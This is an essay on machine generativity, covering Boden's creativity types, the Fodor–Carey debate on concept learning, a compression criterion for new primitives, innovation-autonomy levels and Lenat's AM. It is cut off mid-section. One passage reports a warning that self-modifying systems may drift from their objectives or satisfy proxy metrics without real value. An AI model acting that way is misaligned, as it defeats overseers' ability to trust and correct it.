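# Generativity in AI: Can Machines Create and Improve Concepts and Models on Their Own?

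## What does it mean for a machine to create a concept or a model independently?

Generativity is the ability of a system to form new concepts or models, and to improve them, without a person supplying them. A concept is a reusable idea that covers many cases. "Prime number" covers 2, 3, 5 and infinitely many others, and "entropy" applies to both steam engines and coded messages. People have wanted machines that could do this since the field of artificial intelligence began. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden (2009) points out that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many regard as the birth of AI, already listed "creativity", "invention" and "discovery" among its aims.

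"Generative AI" is a more modest term than "generativity" and covers programs that produce text, pictures or sound on request. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) uses it mainly for large language models and image or music generators such as Midjourney and Suno. A program that writes a thousand new sonnets is generative AI even if every one relies on a verse form and ideas that poets worked out centuries ago, whereas generativity would be closer to inventing the sonnet.

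The word "model" is also ambiguous. A scientific model is a simplified representation of part of the world that people use to explain and predict it, such as the picture of the atom as a small solar system. An AI model is a trained neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit data. An AI model might predict the positions of the planets very well and still contain nothing that an astronomer would recognise as a law of gravity. Whether AI can improve models is therefore two questions, one about sciences such as physics and biology and one about software.

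### Language models, agents and verifiers

Most of the systems now in dispute have a large language model at their core. As Franceschelli and Musolesi explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, such a model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to produce sentences. Training sets the model's billions of internal numbers. In the first and longest stage, a computer adjusts them until the predictions fit a huge body of text. In a shorter second stage, called fine-tuning, it adjusts them again to make answers that people approved of, or that were correct, more likely.

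An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a task, and the model writes its reasoning and code that calls a tool, such as a search engine. The program then runs the code and includes the result in the model's next input. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without code. The model's weights usually stay the same throughout, so new information is stored only in the agent's notes and files.

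A verifier is any procedure that scores or checks a candidate answer, such as a set of software tests or an experiment. In mathematics, the strictest verifiers use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and that the formal proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A successful check establishes that a theorem follows from its premises, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that the definitions used along the way were good.

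### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever had them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that are new in all of history (H-creative). The distinction matters for machines because a program that works out Ohm's law from old measurements is P-creative at best. Boden also classifies new ideas by how they arise.

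Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploration produces new results within an accepted style or theory, whose rules define a space of possibilities. Painting one more impressionist picture is exploration, and so, she thinks, is nearly everything that professional scientists do. Transformation changes or drops one of those rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Her example is benzene. While chemists assumed that all organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms, nobody could propose a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé closed the string into a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring the structures this made possible.

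The benzene story makes the line between exploring a space and transforming it look sharper than it is. Boden reports an objection, which she credits to Wiggins, that transformation is only exploration one level up, among sets of rules. She answers that exploring leaves the rules alone, while transforming changes some of them. But she concedes that any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. The same difficulty arises in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns the three kinds of creativity into operations for a language model. Its transformational operation rewrites the rules that are open to change and keeps the task's fixed requirements, so what counts as a transformation depends on which rules are treated as changeable.

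In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Programs could combine stored ideas "until kingdom come", but they lacked the world knowledge that lets a person tell the few interesting combinations from the rest. Language models trained on much of the web have since acquired much of that knowledge. Boden thought transformation was feasible because a program can contain rules for changing its own rules, although most people assumed it was out of reach. In an essay for the website IAI, she wrote that the real difficulty was relevance, or value, because programs that mutated their own rules often needed a person to pick out the results worth keeping.

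*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) dismisses Boden's whole scheme as outgrown. It argues that Boden designed the scheme around human creators, for whom transformation is rare and laborious, and that it is poorly suited to systems that produce many candidates quickly. It also argues that academics find the scheme comforting because it lets them go from calling a system's work "exploratory" to calling it "sophisticated search", and then "not really creative". That may well be a fair complaint about how people use the scheme. But the three kinds describe how a new idea relates to the old rules, and one can ask that about any idea, whether a person or a machine produced it.

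Generativity does not match any of the three exactly. Kekulé's ring was a transformation and gave chemists a new concept. Harvey's pump combined two old concepts and arguably gave physiology a new scientific model without adding a concept. Recombination, the joining of known ideas or methods without adding one, can therefore be enough to create a new model, but creating a new concept is harder.

A machine can produce a new thing without producing a new concept. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that was evolving electronic oscillators in real hardware with a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to candidate designs and breeds from the best. The team ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a background signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order in which someone had set the switches and a soldering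 iron that happened to be plugged in. Nobody designed that circuit or could have foreseen it, but the idea of a radio receiver came from the researchers, who already had it when they inspected the board.

### Who chooses what

"Independently" is also ambiguous. A discovery involves at least four choices: which problem to work on, which method to use, which concepts to describe things in, and what will count as success. For each choice, we can ask whether a person or the machine made it.

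BACON, a family of discovery programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the mid-1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. Its builders supplied the data, primed it to look for mathematical relations and told it to try the simplest first, testing for a constant or a straight line before a ratio or a product. Boden grants that BACON found the answers itself, but says that its makers had "spoon-fed" it the questions. She suggests that the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all.

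*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) recalls Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals, methods and tests of success, and ill-structured ones, which somebody must formulate before anyone can solve them. Recent scales of machine autonomy tend to place the ability to formulate problems at the highest level. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model developed partly with AI agents, an AI at level 4 plans and carries out research within objectives that people have set, while an AI at level 5 also identifies the objectives.

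The choice of method is easier to measure, because a tester can take help away in stages. *ASI-Bench* (2026) did so with scientific research tasks. Taking away the step-by-step guidance hurt AI systems badly. Taking away the method too cost them only another 2.48 points, from 29.10 to 26.62. Choosing a method seems not to be the main obstacle, then; turning it into a complete procedure is. (Scores were already low by that stage, which leaves less room for a second fall.)

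*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes six levels of scientific autonomy, and only the last includes creating new concepts. A system at level 3 already runs its own experiments and updates a model, but only within a question and an experimental space that people set. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) lists creating concepts, choosing the problem and reformulating it among the human contributions that deserve credit. Guo would also give no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, so a concept would stop counting once such a tool could have produced it.

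People nearly always set the standard of success. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program altered its own image-making rules at random and showed twelve pictures at a time. A human viewer picked one or two to breed, because Sims did not know which visual qualities to favour. Today's benchmarks select automatically, but people still set the criterion beforehand. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a "problem manifest" that fixes the question, what would count as a solution, and a hidden verifier with its scoring rule. A system working under such a manifest may find something startling, but it searches within a frame, meaning a fixed set of building blocks, allowed solutions and success criteria. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) offers a test of whether a solver goes further, by producing or revising its own framing of what matters instead of optimising one that somebody gave it. AI systems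 that rank hypotheses within a given goal fail this test.

A system can make some of the four choices independently and not others, so a single grade for independence hides most of the useful detail. *ZGCM-1* rates its agents at level 4 for running experiments but at level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms, the part closest to invention. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks four similar questions about robotic laboratories: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It does not cover concepts, but it warns that hours of unattended operation can hide the human labour of building the apparatus beforehand and confirming the result afterwards. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found at least one disclosed point of human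 intervention in 21 of them.

A machine's result can still have value when people supply the problem, methods and standards. Human scientists inherit these too, and a student who solves a supervisor's problem by inventing a concept has still invented it.

### Does creation need an agent with aims?

Even if a machine made all four choices, a number of philosophers would deny that it had created anything, because they think creation must be intentional. Pearson and colleagues call this the intentional agency condition, which requires a creator to be capable of purposeful, self-aware action in pursuit of goals that it consciously represents and desires. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut. If you accidentally knock over a set of paints and they spill onto a canvas and happen to make a new and beautiful picture, you were lucky rather than creative. Elliot Paul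 and Dustin Stokes, who also defend the condition, add that calling someone creative is praise, which makes no sense for a thing that bears no responsibility for what it does.

Pearson and colleagues argue that generative AI has made it untenable to require that a creator have intentions. They observe that defenders of this condition rely mostly on intuitions about how people use the word "creative". AI systems now regularly produce work that lay people and experts call creative, and some of those experts also say that the systems have no conscious aims. Defenders can insist that all these speakers are mistaken, either because they forget to check for intentions or because they imagine intentions that are absent. They can also credit the programmers and the people who write the prompts, but none of those people can accurately envision the output. Boden gives the example of Harold Cohen, who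 called himself a first-class colourist but his painting program AARON a world-class one.

Pearson and colleagues counted phrases in Google's corpus of books and in a news corpus up to 2022, and found that "creative AI" rose steeply in books from about 2017. As they partly admit, this is thin evidence that usage has shifted, because the phrase can occur in a sentence denying that AI is creative and is also a trade label for a type of software. They also cite a 2022 study by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents below humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. These results are roughly what someone who believes creativity requires agency would have predicted.

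The stronger half of their argument explains what was right about the spilled-paint example without relying on the condition. The spill falls short because you could not do it again. They propose that creativity is an ability: the system's internal organisation lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a way that is neither random nor mere rule-following. Stated intentions, repeated success and adaptation to obstacles are all good evidence of this ability, but none of them is necessary. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but readers can infer from its planning and the many smaller feats within it that she could have written another.

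The proposal builds on Peter Langland-Hassan's *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, which reviews the usual reasons for doubt, including the claim that a network merely reproduces patterns in its training data. Langland-Hassan likens a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The notes harmonise when you strum it, and this is no accident, even if nobody intended that particular sound. Pearson and colleagues reply that a single strum might still be a fluke, or the first of many identical ones, so they ask for a repeatable ability.

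Other writers require more than new and valuable output, though they differ about what. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist creativity, which can be judged from the product, from ontological creativity, which concerns the process and whoever goes through it. They credit language-model agents with functionalist creativity in its combinational and exploratory forms, but argue that the agents lack intention, any interest of their own in a task, and learning that carries over from one episode to the next. They also deny that such agents can achieve transformational creativity, because a language model samples from a probability model of human language. In their view, even a tool that an agent writes for itself fills a gap in the existing space without changing that space.

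They wrote this in April 2026, before the year's large mathematical proofs, but their argument was already weaker than it looks. They make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from the human pattern, and rewarding a model for answers that pass a verifier, whether or not a person would have written them, could have that effect. They also name things that would change their minds, such as a novel non-Euclidean geometry, so their claim is a forecast about a kind of system and could turn out to be wrong.

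Yong Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, replaces consciousness and subjective intention with ten requirements for machine creativity. A creative machine must represent its environment, notice for itself what is wrong or missing there, intervene, observe the consequences, and update what it knows. The central requirement is "rescoping", which means revising what counts as relevant and what counts as a problem. Without it, a system only iterates within the same frame. Autonomy is therefore not enough for creativity, since a system can carry out a long plan unaided without ever changing that frame. Zeng does not yet offer a way to measure how far a system meets the ten requirements. Two of them, ethical scoping and good "co-living" with humans, describe a desirable kind of creativity but do not help anyone decide whether a concept is new, since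 harmful inventions can also be new.

*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) sets the requirement that bears most directly on concepts. To be generative in its sense, a system must introduce a category that was absent from the prior framework and give a reason why the new structure organises or explains experience better. The paper illustrates this with the psychologist Jean Piaget's studies of children. A young child who sees water poured from a short cup into a tall one may think there is now more of it, because the child equates height with amount. Seeing more pouring will not correct the mistake. The child needs a new concept, conservation, under which the quantity stays the same whatever the shape of the cup. The paper also gives a larger example from astronomy, where Ptolemy's system could accommodate the observations with ever more convoluted adjustments, and the data alone did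 not force anyone to abandon it.

The second condition, that a system can justify why a new category is needed, is the valuable one because it rules out categories that are new but useless, such as all objects whose names have seven letters. Wang and Ji argue that large language models fail both conditions because they extend surface forms, do not generate categories "ex nihilo", and cannot justify the need for a new one. They report no experiment to support this. No human creates categories ex nihilo either. Kekulé, for example, derived the benzene ring from the existing idea of a string of atoms. For true intelligence, Wang and Ji also require a system to reconcile its ideas into reasons and keep an identity over time. But neither condition on generativity itself mentions consciousness or desire, so one can adopt both and stay neutral about the intentional agency condition.

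### Fact and definition

In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) separated four "Lovelace questions", named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. They ask whether computational ideas can help us understand human creativity, whether a computer could appear to be creative, whether it could appear to recognise creativity, and whether it could really be creative. She considered the first three scientific and the last philosophical. In reply, Selmer Bringsjord answered "Yes, obviously!" to the second and third and "No" to the fourth, and listed Boden's own answer to the fourth as "No, probably not". Someone can therefore expect machines to perform impressively and still deny that any machine will really create.

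More of the question about generativity is factual than this suggests. Researchers can check whether a concept was already in the literature, or in a system's training data if developers can search it. Corina Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, recommends studying a system's creativity relative to its training corpus, which is bounded and so allows a definite comparison. Logs can show who made each of the four choices, and researchers can test whether a system can do the same thing twice. Even Wang and Ji's demand for a better explanation has versions that a computer can check, such as whether adding the concept shortens the statement of what people already know.

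Experiments will not settle whether a system without conscious aims should be called "creative", or how much a rule must change before the result counts as a new concept. Writers can only state their criteria and apply them consistently.

Whether an idea is valuable is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of definition. Usefulness is a fact, but judges may take a long time to recognize it, and Boden holds that calling an idea creative always involves a social judgment of this sort. Ignaz Semmelweis said that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and they reviled him for it. If a machine had proposed the same idea, a panel of those doctors would have given it a low score.

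## What would a system need in order to form a new concept?

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express. If he was right, generativity in the strictest sense is impossible for people as well as machines. Most researchers reject his conclusion but disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and their answers indicate roughly what a machine would need.

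*fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, retells Fodor's example of learning a made-up word, "miv". An experimenter shows someone a series of cards, some of which are miv, and rewards correct answers and punishes mistakes. The learner guesses what the miv cards have in common, perhaps that they are red and round, and drops the guess if a card contradicts it. But nobody can guess "red and round" without already being able to think of things as red and round, so the learner finds out from the cards only which idea, among those they already had, goes with the word. Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning.

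If the new concept is instead a primitive, one that has no definition in terms of other concepts, the learner cannot even state the right guess. Either way, testing guesses never adds to the learner's expressive power, the range of thoughts it can form. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this with programming in Python, where no program makes the language able to express something it could not express before. They point out that the argument also covers neural networks, because a network's design fixes in advance the values its weights can take, and training only moves it from one setting to another.

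In 1981 Fodor argued that most ordinary words express primitive concepts, because every attempt to define them in other terms had failed. ("Prime number" is an exception, since mathematicians designed it to have a definition.) If most concepts are primitive and nobody can learn a primitive concept, then most concepts must be innate, even "carburetor", and experience can only trigger them. He added, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he had gone further, arguing that people cannot learn compound concepts either, because anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular".

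The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future culture and technology. That is surely true, but it does not show which step of Fodor's argument is wrong.

### Carey's reply

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey tried to identify the faulty step in Fodor's argument. Her *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) sets out the argument as three premises: all learning consists of confirming hypotheses; learners can build new concepts only by logically combining ones they already have; and most single words express concepts that no such combination can define. She accepts the third premise and denies the first two.

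Her simplest example of learning without hypotheses is how indigo buntings learn to steer by the stars when they migrate. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that one. The bird never compares candidates, because a specialised mechanism computes the answer. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the example extends to concepts, since the bird may already have something like the idea of a north star and learn only where the star is.

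Carey's main case is number. According to *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), infants start with three systems related to quantity, none of which can represent exactly seven. One keeps track of individual objects but stops at three or four. Another estimates the size of larger collections but cannot tell ten from eleven. The third is part of the capacity for language and underlies distinctions such as "a" versus "some".

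Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the count list, but "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first learn what "one" means, then seven to nine months later what "two" means, and then "three" and "four". At each stage they treat all the larger number words as meaning roughly "some". They understand how counting represents number only a year and a half or two years after they start reciting. A child who understands only "one" and "two" on one test gives the same result on all the others, so the difficulty does not come from any particular test.

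Carey calls the process that gets children from the list to the concept Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The memorised list is a placeholder, a set of symbols with a fixed order but no meaning yet. The child notices that the first four words match collections they can already tell apart, and that moving one word along the list means one more object. They then conclude that the same holds for every step. The child never defines "seven" using concepts that an infant has.

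Scientists, she argues, do something similar with placeholders they make up themselves. Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun gave off that drove the planets, and used analogies with light and magnetism to work out the details. Isaac Newton's gravity is a descendant of that idea, but Kepler wanted to explain why the planets move at all, whereas Newton's gravity explains why their motion departs from a constant velocity.

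Georges Rey (2014) raises the main objection in *Innate and Learned*. When children conclude that every step along the list means one more object, they are generalising from a handful of cases, and infinitely many generalisations fit those cases. For instance, each step might add one object up to a hundred and two objects after that. Rey argues that children can choose the right rule over such rivals only if they can already express it, so bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is supposed to explain. He thinks Carey has shown that children gain psychological expressive power, meaning what they can actually use in thought, but that their semantic expressive power, which Fodor was writing about, does not change.

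Carey answers that Rey's notion of "possessing" a concept that one cannot yet use is empty. If it only means having the potential to acquire the concept, everybody agrees that infants possess "quark" and "democracy". A bunting nestling could learn any of a huge number of star patterns, but its brain does not already contain them. Carey concedes that a full account might show that infants' innate logic is rich enough to express arithmetic, in which case she would withdraw the claim that this piece of learning increases expressive power.

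Rey seems right that children must have some bias towards "one more each time" over its strange rivals, since no learner could generalise from a few examples without one. But this does not mean that the child has the concept of seven beforehand, any more than the bunting starts with a map of the sky. Semantic expressive power is also a very generous standard, since by that standard the alphabet already contains every novel.

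### Expressible in principle, unreachable in practice

Rule and Piantadosi accept much of Fodor's logic but argue that he applied it to a kind of learner that does not exist. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine of its type can. Rule and Piantadosi think the human mind has the same universal power, partly because people can learn to use and analyse such systems. Ordinary programming languages have this power, whether or not minds do. A new concept cannot expand what a universal system can express in principle, because the system can already express everything computable. Learning therefore leaves its expressive power unchanged, and we cannot use that fact to determine whether it learns.

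Real minds and computers have limited memory and time, so learning can let them form thoughts they otherwise couldn't. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a thought that needs six. It can still form two thoughts of three symbols each and name them, which psychologists call chunking. The thought that needed six symbols now needs two. With five such names, the same mind could form thoughts that would take fifteen of the original symbols. Fodor himself granted in 1975 that learning a language could help someone in this way, but he thought practical limits had no theoretical interest.

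Michael Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, identifies another flaw in the argument. Fodor assumes that a learner who forms a hypothesis must already have had the ability to form it. But many cognitive scientists think that people generate hypotheses partly at random, and doing something once by luck does not show that you have the ability to do it. Someone who spills paint and happens to make a beautiful picture has not shown that they can paint. Rule and Piantadosi explain that, on this view, a learner who happens on the right combination and labels it can then bring it to mind at will, which they could not do before.

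This suggests that a system could form a concept, in a meaningful sense, by naming a combination that it could not otherwise reach or return to. Under the conditions described so far, it could still name useless combinations.

### When a new primitive repays its cost

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, July 2026) proposes a test for whether a new primitive is worth having. The test uses description length, the number of symbols needed to write something down, which depends on the language used. English speakers can say "prime number" in two words, but someone without the term has to say something like "a whole number above one that nothing divides exactly except one and itself".

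The test compares a language before and after somebody adds a primitive, π. It needs a family of tasks, F, and a search budget, B, which we can think of as the number of candidate solutions that the system can try. Write L(f) for the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within the budget, and count it as infinite if the system finds none. Write L′(f) for the same quantity once the language includes π, and L(π) for the number of symbols it takes to define π in the old language. Cao and Yang call the primitive generative, relative to F and B, if it meets both of these conditions:

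(i) Amortized compression: L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where both sums run over every task f in F.

(ii) Feasibility extension: for some class of tasks in F, L(f) = ∞ but L′(f) < ∞.

Condition (i) means that the primitive shortens solutions across the whole family by at least as much, in total, as its definition adds. Condition (ii) means that the system can solve some tasks it couldn't solve before.

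Suppose a system has written ten programs, each 30 symbols long, that all contain the same 12-symbol fragment. Naming the fragment takes 13 symbols, 12 for the fragment and one for the name. Replacing the fragment with its name shortens each program to 19 symbols, so the total falls from 300 to 203, including the definition. With only one such program, the total would rise from 30 to 32, and with two it would fall from 60 to 51. A two-symbol fragment has to occur four times before naming it saves any symbols.

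The effect on search is much larger. A system that tries programs blindly has 20 options at each of 30 positions, or about 10³⁹ possible programs. With a budget of 10²⁶ candidates, it could try about one in ten trillion of them. Adding the name increases the number of symbols to 21 but shortens the solution to 19 symbols. There are about 10²⁵ programs of that length, so the system can try them all.

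Each new name also makes every later search bigger. Suppose the system adds three more names that none of its solutions use. It now has 24 symbols, there are about 1.7 × 10²⁶ programs of 19 symbols, and it can no longer try them all. So a system has to forget names as well as invent them, and Cao and Yang do recommend regular pruning of stored primitives. (Real systems rarely search blindly. A good guide makes these numbers less drastic, but useless names remain a distraction.)

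If the system could not find the 30-symbol programs at first, it cannot have discovered the fragment by looking at them. It must have found it in easier tasks, which is quite possible because there are only about 4 × 10¹⁵ programs of 12 symbols. The order in which a system is given its tasks can therefore determine which concepts it forms, much as children need to understand "one", "two" and "three" before they can make sense of the rest of the counting list.

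The criterion also fits Fodor's argument. If the search budget were unlimited, no primitive definable in the old language could meet condition (ii), because the system could solve the same tasks by writing out the definition in place of the name. Fodor's conclusion therefore holds for a learner with an unlimited budget but fails for every actual learner. The criterion also implies that faster hardware can stop a primitive from being generative, by letting brute force solve the tasks that used to require it.

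### What the criterion misses

As written, condition (i) does not measure savings once a primitive meets condition (ii). Meeting (ii) means that at least one task in the family had an infinite length beforehand, so the right-hand side of (i) is infinite. If the system can now solve every task in the family, the left-hand side is finite and the primitive passes, however many symbols it takes to define. If any task remains unsolved, both sides are infinite and the primitive fails, however much it shortens the other programs. The comparison between 300 and 203 symbols therefore makes sense only if the system, or somebody else, already has the long programs.

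Summing only over tasks that were already solvable could repair the formula, but it would exclude a primitive whose only merit is making new tasks solvable. One could instead give each unsolved task a large but finite penalty, but someone would have to decide how large. Cao and Yang acknowledge that their definitions need further development, and I would not reject the idea of a criterion because of this slip.

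The term L(π) creates a more serious limit. It assumes that the old language can define the new primitive, so every primitive that passes is shorthand for a combination of old ones. Many of the concepts that interest Carey can't be defined this way. She argues that someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time immediately forms a concept of that kind of animal, and that the concept has no definition because the person would be ready to revise any belief about kangaroos. The formula has no obvious place for such a concept. It also fits poorly with Cao and Yang's own contrast between inventing primitives and recombining existing ones, because under the formula an invented primitive is a recombination that the system has named, kept and reused. That may well be the right view, but it makes the difference between recombination and invention one of degree.

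The criterion also leaves out explanation. The shared 12-symbol fragment might just be a standard opening that every program needs to run. Naming it would save just as many symbols and shrink the search just as much, but it wouldn't help anyone understand anything better.

A shorter description is sometimes a worse explanation. A jeweller who only has to sort a tray of metal does better with "yellow, heavy and never tarnishes" than with "the element with atomic number 79", which takes a good deal of chemistry to define. But only the atomic number helps to explain why the metal behaves as it does. A defender of the compression criterion can reply that sorting the tray is too small a family of tasks. Across the whole of chemistry, atomic number saves many times the length that its definition adds, so perhaps explaining well is the same as compressing well over a wide enough family of tasks.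 This is a good reply, and it would partly meet Wang and Ji's demand for a reason why a new category organises experience better. It also means that the verdict on a concept depends largely on which family of tasks somebody chooses.

Kepler's *vis motrix* is a harder case for the defender. Someone who wants to predict where Mars will be next month needs the shape of its orbit and the rule for its speed. A name for whatever pushes the planet adds a symbol without removing any others, so the term would have failed condition (i) for this task. Much of its value became clear only with Newton.

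### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang argue that two gaps separate current AI from open-ended innovation. One is the vocabulary gap, the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives rather than recombining the ones people supplied. As an example, they imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to an AI model that has never seen any mathematics, and ask whether it would come up with the concept of number by itself and keep using it.

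The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value shows only after later use. Cao and Yang distinguish this from verification that is merely slow. A drug trial can take years, but researchers know beforehand what would count as success. Nobody could have specified this for "entropy" or "gene", because the theories and technologies that justified these concepts depended on having them. In terms of the formula, nobody can write down the family of tasks F when the system has to decide whether to keep the primitive, so the criterion is easier to apply in hindsight.

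Human science copes partly because many people pursue different ideas, including some that look unpromising. Cao and Yang suggest that AI might likewise need a population of exploring agents that keep apparently useless concepts for a while. They also propose easily measured substitutes for the missing verifier, such as how much a concept compresses what the system already knows, which developers would correct whenever real results arrive. They warn that a system able to revise its own standards may drift from its original objectives, or learn to satisfy the substitute without producing anything of value, so they want human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

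### Four levels of innovation autonomy

The two gaps are the basis for a ladder of "innovation autonomy" with four levels.

| Level | What the system can change | Who sets the standard of success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; it answers in the vocabulary it started with | People | Ordinary chatbots, simple tool-using agents |
| L1 | Its candidate solutions, over many rounds of scoring | People, through a fixed verifier | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with tests |
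| L2 | Also some of its building blocks or research plans | People, through benchmarks, simulators and objectives | DreamCoder, AI co-scientists, autonomous laboratories |
| L3 | Its primitives and its own standards | The system | None |

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds on the best ones in the next round. This can produce new results, but the programming language and the scoring method stay the same. DreamCoder adds to its language by storing fragments that recur in its own programs as new primitives, but people still choose its tasks and evaluator. Cao and Yang write that "the top rung is empty", and that larger models, longer inputs and more tools would not necessarily bring a system closer to it.

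The ladder helps separate a search that improves its answers from one that improves its language, but L2 blurs that distinction by grouping DreamCoder with AI co-scientists, which generate hypotheses, experimental plans and paper drafts. DreamCoder expands its vocabulary, while a system could draft a hundred research plans without adding a single primitive. The ladder also has no level for a system that revises its evaluator while keeping its vocabulary fixed. Cao and Yang mention a partial example, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its verifier along with the program that the verifier scores. Their separate chart, with one axis for vocabulary and another for the verifier, represents such cases better.

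The top level, L3, also demands far more than a new concept. A system at L3 has to notice what is missing, decide which gaps are worth pursuing, invent primitives, reuse them in different contexts and revise its own standards. Kekulé gave chemistry the benzene ring without changing how chemists judge a structure. A machine could do the equivalent and still fall short of L3, so even if no machine has reached that level, some may have formed new concepts at lower ones. Cao and Yang accept something like this in a footnote, where they say that DreamCoder already does a bounded version of concept invention.

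### Does "no current system" follow from the argument?

Cao and Yang say of their number example that "no current system does this". None of their points quite shows that this is impossible in principle, though three might seem to.

A useful idea that a model forms during a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, unless an agent saves it to a file or developers train later versions on it. Cao and Yang recommend much the same remedies, so the memory problem they describe is an engineering problem.

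Developers first train language models to predict the next token, which rewards useful abstractions only indirectly. Indirect rewards can still be effective. Natural selection favored human ancestors who survived and had children, and their descendants developed algebra. To find out how far prediction leads to new concepts, researchers have to look inside trained models and test what they can do.

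Work by Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, which Cao and Yang cite, makes the most formal point, that a system cannot discover anything outside the range of things it could produce if retraining never widens that range. But a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so the text that defines a new concept is usually within its range from the start, although it may be so improbable that the model would never produce it in practice. The barrier is then the search budget, as it was with Fodor.

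The claim is therefore about the systems that existed in July 2026, and it could stop being true at any time. The evidence for it is also rather thin, since Cao and Yang report no experiment. Their number example sets a higher standard than children meet. According to Carey, a child starts with three innate systems for handling quantity and learns an existing count list from adults. Humanity did invent number without a teacher, but this took many people a very long time.

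A fairer experiment would give the model some equivalent of the child's starting point, a place to store new symbols, and a series of tasks that the idea of quantity would make shorter. Researchers could then check whether the model introduces a symbol for quantity, whether it applies the symbol to new kinds of objects, and whether its performance drops when they delete the symbol. The training data would be a problem because number appears in almost everything people write, from dates and prices to the plural "s".

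## How did programs built to invent concepts work, and where did they stop?

In 1975 Douglas Lenat, a graduate student at Stanford, ran something close to the number experiment. His program, AM, started with concepts about sets and lists but none about number, and within about an hour of computing time it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. Researchers argued for the next decade about how much of this the program had done on its own.

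Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 concepts, among them "set", "union", "delete", "equality" and "compose" (doing one operation after another). He meant these to be roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, though he left out shape and space because he was short of programming time and memory. He also gave AM about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for what to try next, which came from an adult who knew mathematics.

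Each concept in AM was a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, known examples and worth. Most slots were blank at first. AM repeatedly chose one slot of one concept and tried to fill it in or check it. The heuristics it applied could fill a slot, propose another task, or open a record for a new concept, whose definition was a short program in Lisp.

### How AM chose its next task

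At any moment there were thousands of slots to work on, so AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason and a score for that reason between 0 and 1,000. One formula combined the scores:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The Rs are the scores of the reasons, and A, F and C are the worth of the type of action, the slot and the concept. The first factor cannot exceed 1. For example, the task of checking the examples of primes has an A of 100, an F of 700 and a C of 800. If four reasons support it with scores of 200, 300, 200 and 500, the first factor is 0.648 and the bracket is 630, so the priority is 408. AM always took the task with the highest priority and could spend roughly a second on it for every ten points.

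This formula was Lenat's first guess, and he never had to change it. When he reset the worth of every starting concept to 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Picking tasks at random from the top twenty also slowed it about threefold. The "interestingness" scores seem to have saved a lot of time without determining what AM could discover.

### From sets to prime numbers

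The path to primes, which Lenat records task by task, went roughly like this:

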